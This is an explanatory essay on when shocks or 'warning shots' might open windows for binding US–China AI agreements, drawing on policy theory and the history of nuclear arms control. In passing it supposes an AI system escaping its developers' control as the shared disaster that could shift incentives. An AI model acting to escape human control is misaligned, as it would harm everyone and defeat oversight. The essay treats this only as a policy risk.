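# Triggers and political windows for international AI cooperation

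## What would count as binding cooperation on AI, and what exists now

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) includes the declarations, treaties, institutions and diplomatic channels through which governments try to manage the technology's risks together. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any time, but also the prospect of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Diplomats began to work seriously on these systems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Britain convened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the member states of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024. In 2026 the United States and China, which are far ahead of other countries in AI development, set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but neither has accepted a binding limit on what it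 may build.

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes that countries and companies have produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, and calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. News reports tend to call all these documents and initiatives "agreements", which hides large differences in what a government has promised and what happens if it breaks the promise.

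### Declarations, commitments and treaties

Governments use a declaration to record shared aims, usually at the end of a summit, and it creates no obligations between them. In a political commitment, a government promises particular conduct, but the promise is not legally binding. If the government breaks it, it loses credibility and its partners may retaliate.

The US–China dialogue rests on a commitment of this second kind. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for advanced AI in general, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an exchange "in November 2026". The discrepancy is harmless for a series of meetings, but lawyers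 would argue for months over a similar one in a text that capped the size of each side's models.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whether the parties call it a treaty, a convention or a protocol. A verified treaty also includes verification, which means ways for the parties to check each other's compliance, such as inspections or data exchanges. Many treaties are binding but lack verification, so each party relies on its own intelligence services to detect cheating.

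States normally take on a treaty's obligations in stages. Negotiators adopt a text and governments sign it. If the text calls for ratification, a signatory has only shown that it is willing to continue, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It must also refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to the obligations themselves when it ratifies the treaty, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. Entry into force is when the treaty becomes legally binding, according to the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, and multilateral treaties usually require a minimum number of ratifications first. This can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, was signed in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, according to LegaCarta's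 page on the convention. If a treaty does not require ratification, a "definitive signature" binds a state at once, according to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*. States mostly use definitive signature for routine bilateral business, and limits on frontier AI would not be that kind of agreement.

One AI treaty is already partway through these stages. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states.

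Even in force, the convention would restrain frontier AI development very little, because it leaves out national security and defence and gives parties latitude in how they treat private companies, which build most frontier AI. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

China has not signed the convention, so it is not a substantive AI agreement. A substantive agreement is a binding one in which at least the United States and China accept limits or inspections that change what they would otherwise do with advanced AI.

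### A ladder of possible agreements

Proposals for a binding agreement on AI range from a hotline to a cap on the size of models. They differ in what a state gives up and in what it has to show its rival, which is often the more awkward requirement.

| Agreement | What states would do | What they give up | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Keep a line open for reporting and discussing dangerous AI events | Almost nothing, since each side decides when to use it | Whatever they choose to report |
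| Duty to notify | Report defined kinds of event within a set time | The option of silence | Failures at their own laboratories, and so something of what their systems can do |
| Red line | Never allow a named behaviour or use of AI | That one use | Little if they only promise; the inside of military or company systems if others check |
| Testing rules | Put models through agreed tests before release or further training | Control over release dates, and any model that fails | Test results, and possibly access to the models |
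| Limits on training | Stay below a compute threshold, a cap on the calculation that goes into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP) | More capable systems, and the lead these might bring | Where the data centres are, which chips they hold and what the chips are doing |

The order is rough, because how demanding a red line is depends almost entirely on whether anyone checks it. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping adopted one in its least demanding form. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing their understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and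 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text there is no definition of "major", or of what a person must do to count as involved, so an officer who approves whatever the system proposes would still satisfy Bessent's wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

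Chesterman thinks the most serious gap in global rules is the lack of another red line, a ban on AI that people can neither control nor contain. That ban is harder to write because it has to specify the harm it is meant to prevent, and it may be impossible to measure whether an AI is uncontrollable until it is too late.

Verification is the main obstacle to the more binding forms of cooperation. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often identical in function, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. This seems most damaging to red lines and testing rules,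 where inspectors need to know what a model does. A limit on training might partly avoid the problem because outsiders can count large data centres, though the count would not reveal what the chips inside are computing.

By late November 2026, there was no duty to notify, common testing rule, compute threshold or inspection that both the United States and China had accepted. Governments had agreed on an incident channel in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing were still developing it on 12 November, along with a plan to exchange good practice in testing. The human-control understanding existed only in officials' accounts of a conversation. A new United Nations scientific panel on AI had first met in July, but it had no power to restrain anyone. The EU's binding rules on AI models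 became enforceable in August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), but they cover only the EU's own market.

### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

One explanation for the lack of binding cooperation does not assume ill will by the United States or China. Suppose each country can either hold back on frontier AI or race, and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table below gives illustrative scores, with the American score first in each cell and the Chinese score second.

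| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (2 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for China, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise does not solve it, because each side still gains by breaking the promise. Verification can help, because a country that expects its rival to catch it and respond in kind can no longer count on getting 4.

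The answer changes if the race could end in a disaster that strikes both countries whoever is ahead, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. That risk lowers every score in the three cells where somebody races by an expected loss, *d*. Racing against a rival who holds back then scores 4 − *d*, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint if *d* is greater than 1, so the temptation to cheat disappears. Each country still has reason to fear being the only one to hold back, because against a rival who races, racing scores 2 − *d* and restraint only 1 − *d*.

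Each government's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *q* be the probability it gives to its rival's restraint. By holding back, it gains *d* − 1 if the rival does the same and loses 1 if the rival races, so restraint pays when *q*(*d* − 1) > 1 − *q*, which simplifies to *q* > 1/*d*. At *d* = 2, a government needs better than even odds that the other side will hold back, and at *d* = 4 it needs better than one in four. At *d* = 1 or below, no assurance is enough. Both governments also have to see the danger. If one of them puts *d* below 1, it will race regardless, and the other, knowing this, will race too.

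The model leaves out much, including the companies that make many of the decisions. But it separates two changes that could make an agreement more likely: a stronger belief in the danger (*d*) and more confidence in the rival's restraint (*q*).

Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps, both writing in Kreps and colleagues, disagree about *d*. Brundage argues that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the systems improve. If he is right, two racers create more danger than one, and when the second adds more than 1 to the expected loss, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races. Kreps sees the danger in a long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most valuable tasks) when neither side knows what the other has. A faster and more transparent race might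 shorten that period. Transparency is the weak point in her case, as the volume's editors suggest when they ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely.

James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so that even a country far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. That would shrink both the reward for winning the race and the penalty for losing it. But Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and a leader who thinks second place means subjugation will act on the payoffs in the original table.

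### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Beliefs about danger can shift suddenly. A warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future risk from AI seem real to governments or the public while there is still time to act. It may open a policy window, a short period when a major policy change that is normally blocked can pass. Neither guarantees a treaty. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which raised alarm about cyberattacks, Chesterman saw signs in mid-2026 that official attitudes were changing. The Trump administration also provided for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The scheme included a classified benchmarking process, but it was voluntary and purely domestic.

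Some analysts expect real cooperation only after a severe crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes. They think better summits will not change either position, but a crisis could, by making inaction too damaging. They do not wish for one, but advise preparing treaty frameworks and red lines beforehand. Chesterman writes more bluntly that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", though he allows that states have sometimes moved quickly without a major catastrophe, as they did over the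 ozone layer.

Others regard waiting as reckless. Liao told VOA that lethal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants governments to work out the scenarios before that happens. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and says it cannot wait until 2027. Both groups want preparation now, but they disagree about whether governments will accept limits without a disaster, and whether the first disaster would leave anyone in a position to negotiate. Governments can repair the damage after a banking collapse, but they might not be able to if an AI system escaped human control.

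A third group rejects binding limits, for different reasons. Trump told the November gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to be careful". Bessent holds that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both object to the goal itself, whereas Vaynman and Volpe want a safer competition but doubt that a universal treaty is the right means. They propose instead an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that enforces standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A shock might change a president's mind about regulation, but models would still be just as hard to inspect.

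## Theories of when a shock changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon built his multiple streams framework around the gap between noticing a problem and having a workable response to it. A president who changes his mind about AI, for example, still needs an agreement to sign. Kingdon set out the framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in Washington to find out why a few problems reach the top of a government's agenda while most never do. Writers on AI governance use his framework to explain why a warning shot might or might not lead to a treaty.

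### How Kingdon's streams join

Kingdon thought that leaders noticing a problem, officials drawing up options and leaders picking the best one could happen in any order. He drew on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who saw organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). In Kingdon's version, problems, solutions and politics move through government in three separate streams, and a major change needs all three to meet.

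The problem stream holds the issues that compete for attention. Officials learn of them from statistics, feedback on existing programmes and sudden events. The attention a problem gets depends heavily on how people frame it and only loosely on how serious it is. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of tobacco, which people have seen both as a source of jobs and tax revenue and as part of a public health epidemic. AI can be framed in at least as many ways. Leaders who see an incident as a security breach will turn to their intelligence services, and leaders who see it as a faulty product will turn to consumer regulators, and they can do either without a treaty.

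In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, legislative staff and interest groups work on proposals, often for years and sometimes with a different problem in mind. They circulate papers, testify at hearings and trim their ideas until colleagues can accept them, which Kingdon called "softening". A proposal tends to survive if it looks technically feasible, fits specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and has a reasonable chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. A cap on AI training would be unlikely to look technically feasible until inspectors could reliably verify it.

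The politics stream contains the national mood, pressure from organised interests and the people who hold office. Policymakers need both the motive and the power to adopt a solution. Sometimes sitting leaders change their minds, but in many cases adoption takes an election or a new balance of power in the legislature.

A policy window can open because of a problem, such as a disaster, or because of politics, such as an election, so some windows are predictable. In Kingdon's theory, policy entrepreneurs then link a solution to the problem. They may be ministers, lobbyists or leaders of interest groups, and they wait with a "pet solution" until a suitable problem comes along. They can rarely start from scratch once the window is open, because making a proposal acceptable takes far longer than attention lasts. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers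 know a solution already exists. If so, a ready draft agreement would help keep the window open and give governments something to sign.

Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A summary of Kingdon on Commons Library, a resource site for campaigners, lists the usual reasons: the problem appears solved, people decide the effort is making no progress, the crisis passes or a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. An apparent solution is a particular hazard for AI, because a voluntary pledge that companies sign a month after an incident lets leaders claim they have acted and may use up the attention that a binding agreement would need.

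### Which shocks matter, and how much they change

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the term to something he could measure. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he defined a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

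With this definition, Birkland could ask which features of an event draw attention, such as the number of deaths, the value of damaged property or the number of people at risk. Kingdon's framework does not predict which features matter. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often tried to expand or contain the issue afterwards.

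That contest is partly about time. Advocates of change hurry while the public is alarmed. Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that their opponents try to slow the debate until people notice the remedy's drawbacks. An AI company that opposed limits could succeed by delaying the decision for long enough, even if it lost the argument in the week after a disaster.

A large event does not always change policy. School shootings in the United States capture attention but do not often lead to policy change, according to DeLeo and colleagues, because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which windows tended to open after accumulated experience rather than single events. COVID-19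 fits Birkland's definition badly, since experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months and across the world. It still profoundly affected Congress's agenda, but by early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues saw little learning that would help with similar hazards. A gradual rise in AI-enabled fraud would probably behave more like a pandemic than an oil spill, and a run of similar incidents might do more to change policy than one spectacular failure.

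Kingdon and Birkland concentrate on moments of change and say less about the long quiet periods in between, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones examined in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of officials and interests often holds a "policy monopoly" over a subject and protects it by presenting the subject as technical, or as a problem already largely solved. Outsiders lose interest, and policy changes in small steps. When the subject does get attention, the attention is usually critical and draws in legislators, courts and agencies that had left it alone. Each newcomer attracts more attention, so the change reinforces itself. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Ansell, Boin and Kuipers write in *Institutional crisis and the policy agenda* that crises are a common explanation for the sudden breaks.

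Their theory also makes a prediction about the size of policy changes. In later work on government budgets, Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators found many tiny annual changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would contain. They attribute this pattern to friction, the rules and habits that hold policy in place until the pressure is strong enough to overcome them. The more friction there is, the longer policy stays stable and the more it changes when it eventually shifts.

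Treaties face a lot of friction because every party can refuse. If the pattern carries over, there should be long periods without binding limits on AI and then perhaps one large step, rather than steady progress from an incident channel to a duty to notify and then to limits on training. The theory also doesn't predict the direction of that step, since a shock that breaks up a policy monopoly can shift control of the issue to the military as easily as to regulators.

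### When two governments must move together

Kingdon, Birkland, and Baumgartner and Jones all began with American domestic politics. Researchers have since applied Kingdon's framework abroad. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count studies of 66 countries published between 2014 and 2022. Proposals cross borders fairly easily. Cairney and Zahariadis, for example, mention tobacco control measures that originated internationally before the EU and the United Kingdom adopted them. Several governments can therefore draw on one draft treaty, but each still has its own national mood, lobbies and election calendar.

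In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with domestic groups at another. The "win-set" is the range of international agreements that the domestic side would accept, and a deal is possible only if the win-sets of all the governments overlap. Acceptance at home may require a formal vote, as in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. It may also be informal. China's leaders, who face no opposition party, would still want the cooperation of the armed forces, the security ministries and the companies that build AI models.

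Suppose negotiators rate the inspections in an AI treaty from 0, for none, to 10, for full access to model weights. American senators will accept nothing below 6 because they expect cheating, while the Chinese leadership fears espionage and will accept nothing above 4, so no treaty can satisfy both. If an incident then frightens only the Americans, the senators may raise their minimum to 7 to be more certain of catching cheating, which widens the gap. If it frightens both sides, the senators might settle for 5 and the Chinese leadership might tolerate 6, making any treaty between 5 and 6 possible. Better monitoring technology could also make a treaty possible, without an incident, by giving the senators the same assurance from less intrusive inspections.

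Putnam noticed that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that his legislature would never accept more. When both sides do this, there may be no deal that both can accept. He also distinguished a government that breaks its word on purpose from one that cannot keep it. For example, Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Rivals who remember cases like this will put less trust in an American signature.

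Windows for agreement between states are much rarer than windows within them because the states must be ready at the same time. If a policy window on AI were open one-tenth of the time in Washington and one-tenth of the time in Beijing, and the two opened independently, both would be open one-hundredth of the time. If the same events always opened both, they would be open together one-tenth of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an incident that harms both countries could help negotiators far more than a worse incident that harms only one. Both windows also have to stay open while diplomats write the text and legislatures consider it.

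### Two lists of conditions from past crises

The AI governance analyst Ben Norman compared the international response to several earlier shocks, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the discovery of the ozone hole and COVID-19. He concluded that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions are in place:

- **Existing institutions:** a body with technical expertise and enough diplomatic standing to convene governments and draft a treaty.
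- **Clear attribution:** unambiguous evidence of what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm:** damage that several countries feel directly.
- **Political alignment:** incentives strong enough to overcome rivalry between states.
- **Available solutions:** technical or policy responses that governments can use at once.

In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues used the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 to identify four factors that affect whether a shock changes policy. Framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a collective threat. Legitimate authority lets a few officials or experts decide quickly and get past those who would normally block them; when authority is contested, responses fragment or stall. Institutional pathways are the legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn decisions into action.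 Aligned incentives keep a reform in place after the alarm has faded, and Wilkinson and colleagues largely credit policy entrepreneurs with building the coalitions behind it.

| Norman's condition | Nearest match in Wilkinson and colleagues | Kingdon's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Institutional pathways, and partly legitimate authority | Policy |
| Clear attribution | Framing, which is harder to dispute when the cause is plain | Problem |
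| Cross-border harm | Not one of the four, but prominent in their financial crisis case | Problem |
| Political alignment | Aligned incentives | Politics |
| Available solutions | Not one of the four, though they recommend preparing treaty texts | Policy |

The lists agree most closely on institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Norman doubts that governments could have agreed on two conventions within five months of Chernobyl without the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The lists also agree more on harm and attribution than their headings suggest. In the financial crisis, all the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at once, and officials understood how the contagion spread. Wilkinson and colleagues count both among the main reasons for the coordinated response.

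Legitimate authority has no full counterpart in Norman's list and does not fit easily with Putnam's argument. An emergency may let a president ignore the usual opponents for a few weeks, but they matter again when the Senate has to vote on a treaty. The financial reforms largely avoided this difficulty because regulators agreed on common standards and each country then wrote them into its own rules. Limits on AI could be adopted the same way, though a rival would have less reason to trust them.

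The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rest on a handful of famous cases. Both include COVID-19, and both use Chernobyl as an example of success. Neither is a statistical test, and Norman offers his list only as a rough map, since the conditions overlap. Neither list specifies how many conditions are enough, or whether a very strong one can make up for a missing one.

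### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. The release was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it had not killed anyone or closed a hospital, so it meets only part of Birkland's definition. It is closer to Kingdon's CAT scanner, a symbol that gave shape to something people already vaguely sensed. Policy entrepreneurs then worked to have it treated as a policy problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics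 and nuclear war. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit.

The policy stream contained few usable proposals. The pause letter did not explain how one country would check that another had stopped. OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the IAEA, but nobody had drafted a charter for it, and the summit was five months away. Governments did have less demanding options ready: a declaration, a scientific report and national bodies to test models.

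The politics stream was only partly favourable. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. The Biden administration was willing to take part, but it had relied on voluntary commitments from companies. The executive order it issued two days before the summit placed what Wilkinson and colleagues call "minimal binding constraints" on model development. China sent a vice-minister even though Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to the country two weeks before the summit.

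On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration fell within every government's "win-set", Putnam's term for the international agreements that could win approval at home, because it required nothing that a leader would have to defend to a domestic audience. The more practical results needed less agreement between rivals. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, and on the summit's second day a smaller group without China backed government testing of new models.

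In the EU, by comparison, the same shock led to binding law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared the EU already had a draft, a legislature and a procedure. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the draft. France and Germany lobbied successfully to weaken the requirements, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount, but the act passed in 2024. One would expect this from Kingdon's framework, since the binding law came where a draft already existed.

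A draft treaty would probably not have changed the outcome at Bletchley. The summit lacked several conditions on Norman's list: a trusted institution, any harm to attribute or share, alignment between Washington and Beijing, and a workable solution. A draft would have supplied only the last of these, and the two governments were unlikely to adopt it in the middle of a dispute over chips.

### Hindsight and prediction

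A critic could reply that this account would have fitted any outcome at Bletchley. If governments had signed a treaty, the same analyst could still have found a window, an entrepreneur and a favourable mood. Birkland accepts much of this criticism. He calls his own theory, like Kingdon's, "entirely retrodictive", because researchers cannot know how much attention an event will command until they have watched its effects, which he did for about two years in his own work. Cairney (2017) complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the framework superficially. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles citing Kingdon's work and kept only 334 as genuine applications. An earlier review concluded that researchers use the same terms but define them differently.

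The best reply is to predict what could pass if a window opened, and to give up predicting when one will open. Researchers have begun to test a common hypothesis that an issue is more likely to rise on the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Much of that readiness is visible before a shock. An analyst can check whether a draft treaty exists, whether inspectors have tried out its verification methods, whether an institution has a mandate to convene the parties, and how many senators have said they would vote for it. If the analyst records the answers in advance, the resulting prediction can be proved wrong. For example, a substantive AI agreement that the United States and China improvised within weeks, with no prepared text and no existing forum, would count heavily against the framework.

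The politics stream is still the hardest to predict. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to sponsor any environmental treaty. By 1987 it was pressing for a strong agreement to protect the ozone layer, after its secretary of state had accepted the evidence and the chemical industry had dropped its opposition. An observer who had recorded every stream in 1984 would have judged the science and the negotiating forum correctly but would not have foreseen the administration's support.

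## Nuclear crises and the arms control agreements that followed them

Advocates of preparing for a warning shot often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, the first treaty to regulate their nuclear competition. The political scientist Graham Allison presents these steps and the larger treaties of the following decade as lessons from the crisis. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022), he writes that Kennedy came away convinced that each side had to accept limits to get them from the other. But diplomats had already been negotiating a test ban for four years when the crisis began, and the dispute that had blocked them continued after it ended.

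### The test-ban talks before Cuba

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that it yielded 15 megatons, when the testers had expected 8. Dangerous fallout covered about 5,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. Bravo nearly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and it made radioactive fallout a worldwide political issue.

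Serious talks still took more than four years to begin. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the early proposals as propaganda. In 1955 the Soviet Union offered a test ban in a package that would have closed all foreign military bases. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower tied his offer to inspections and a halt in producing bomb material, which ensured that the Soviets would refuse.

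The Soviet Union increased the pressure on 31 March 1958 by announcing that it would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report gave Eisenhower enough confidence to suspend American tests, and formal talks began on 31 October. All three nuclear powers, including Britain, then observed a moratorium.

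The talks soon stalled over underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on seismographs. New American data suggested that the problem was much worse than the Geneva scientists had thought, so the United States wanted more inspections. The data were misleading because the US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but secrecy hid the mistake for several years.

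By the spring of 1960, negotiators had agreed on most of a treaty that would have banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones and placed a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for a summit in Paris in May. The chance of an agreement ended after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The existing moratorium on testing collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

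| Date | Step | Months since previous step (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1954 | Castle Bravo | – |
| 31 October 1958 | Talks and moratorium begin | 56 |
| 1 May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down the U-2 | 18 |
| 1 September 1961 | Soviet Union resumes testing | 16 |
| 27 August 1962 | Britain and the US propose two draft treaties | 12 |
| 16–28 October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | 2 |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline agreement | 8 |
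| 5 August 1963 | Signature of the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1.5 |

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) wrote the two draft test ban treaties of August 1962. One banned all nuclear tests, while the other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but did not cover underground tests. Moscow immediately rejected both. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that negotiators based the final treaty on the second draft. They therefore already had a usable text seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis began.

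### What the missile crisis changed

According to Allison, Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The crisis ended when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both connected their fear to a test ban almost immediately. In his reply to Khrushchev on 28 October, Kennedy wrote that events had nearly become "unmanageable" and proposed giving priority to nuclear proliferation and a test ban (Department of State, 1962). Khrushchev wrote on 19 December that with the Cuban crisis over they could solve "a far simpler question", and offered two or three inspections a year. Goodby thinks Khrushchev had lost interest in the test ban after the U-2 affair and that the Cuban crisis changed his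 attitude. Moscow had withdrawn its inspection offer in 1961 and renewed it within eight weeks of the end of the crisis, which is the best evidence that the crisis mattered.

The hotline owed even more to the crisis. Messages between the two leaders had taken up to 11 hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador recalled handing urgent telegrams to a messenger and hoping he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). A direct link had been proposed as early as 1958, without success, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020). After the crisis, the United States submitted a paper on 12 December 1962, Moscow accepted the idea on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June. The teletype link was working by 30 August.

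The hotline benefited both sides directly and required neither to give up weapons, which helps explain the speed of the agreement. It did not guarantee calm. The two governments exchanged twenty messages on it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and the Soviet Union threatened military action in its last messages.

Private channels also mattered more after Cuba, partly because the official talks kept going wrong. In *Looking Back*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes one that ran through Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped lead the American campaign against nuclear testing. According to Wittner, Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962, five days before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about inspections. He went back in April 1963, when Khrushchev felt that the Americans had cheated him, and got him to accept that the quarrel was "an honest misunderstanding".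 Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a major speech about peace. Kennedy gave it at American University on 10 June, promising to stop testing in the atmosphere if others did the same and announcing new talks in Moscow.

Kennedy also chose not to respond when American sensors picked up what might have been a Soviet test in the atmosphere in June 1963. The State Department wanted a public statement and a message to the Soviet foreign minister, but Kennedy took the advice of Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, to stay silent.

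### The dispute over inspections

The misunderstanding was over how many inspections a year the United States would accept. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four, and on that basis he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to allow two or three. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, down from the earlier American demand of twelve to twenty. Talks in New York in January 1963 broke down over the difference.

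Burr and Montford found that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to carry them out. The gap may therefore have been only two inspections a year, but domestic opposition left both leaders little room to compromise. Kennedy thought the Senate would reject such a low number after officials had recently insisted on twenty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were hostile to a full test ban. Khrushchev had already taken a risk with his own military. He also had a reason for secrecy that he could hardly give the Americans, which was that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as he wrote in his memoirs. In Putnam's terms, the Cuban missile crisis had not shifted the two leaders' win-sets (the agreements each could get accepted at home) enough for them to overlap.

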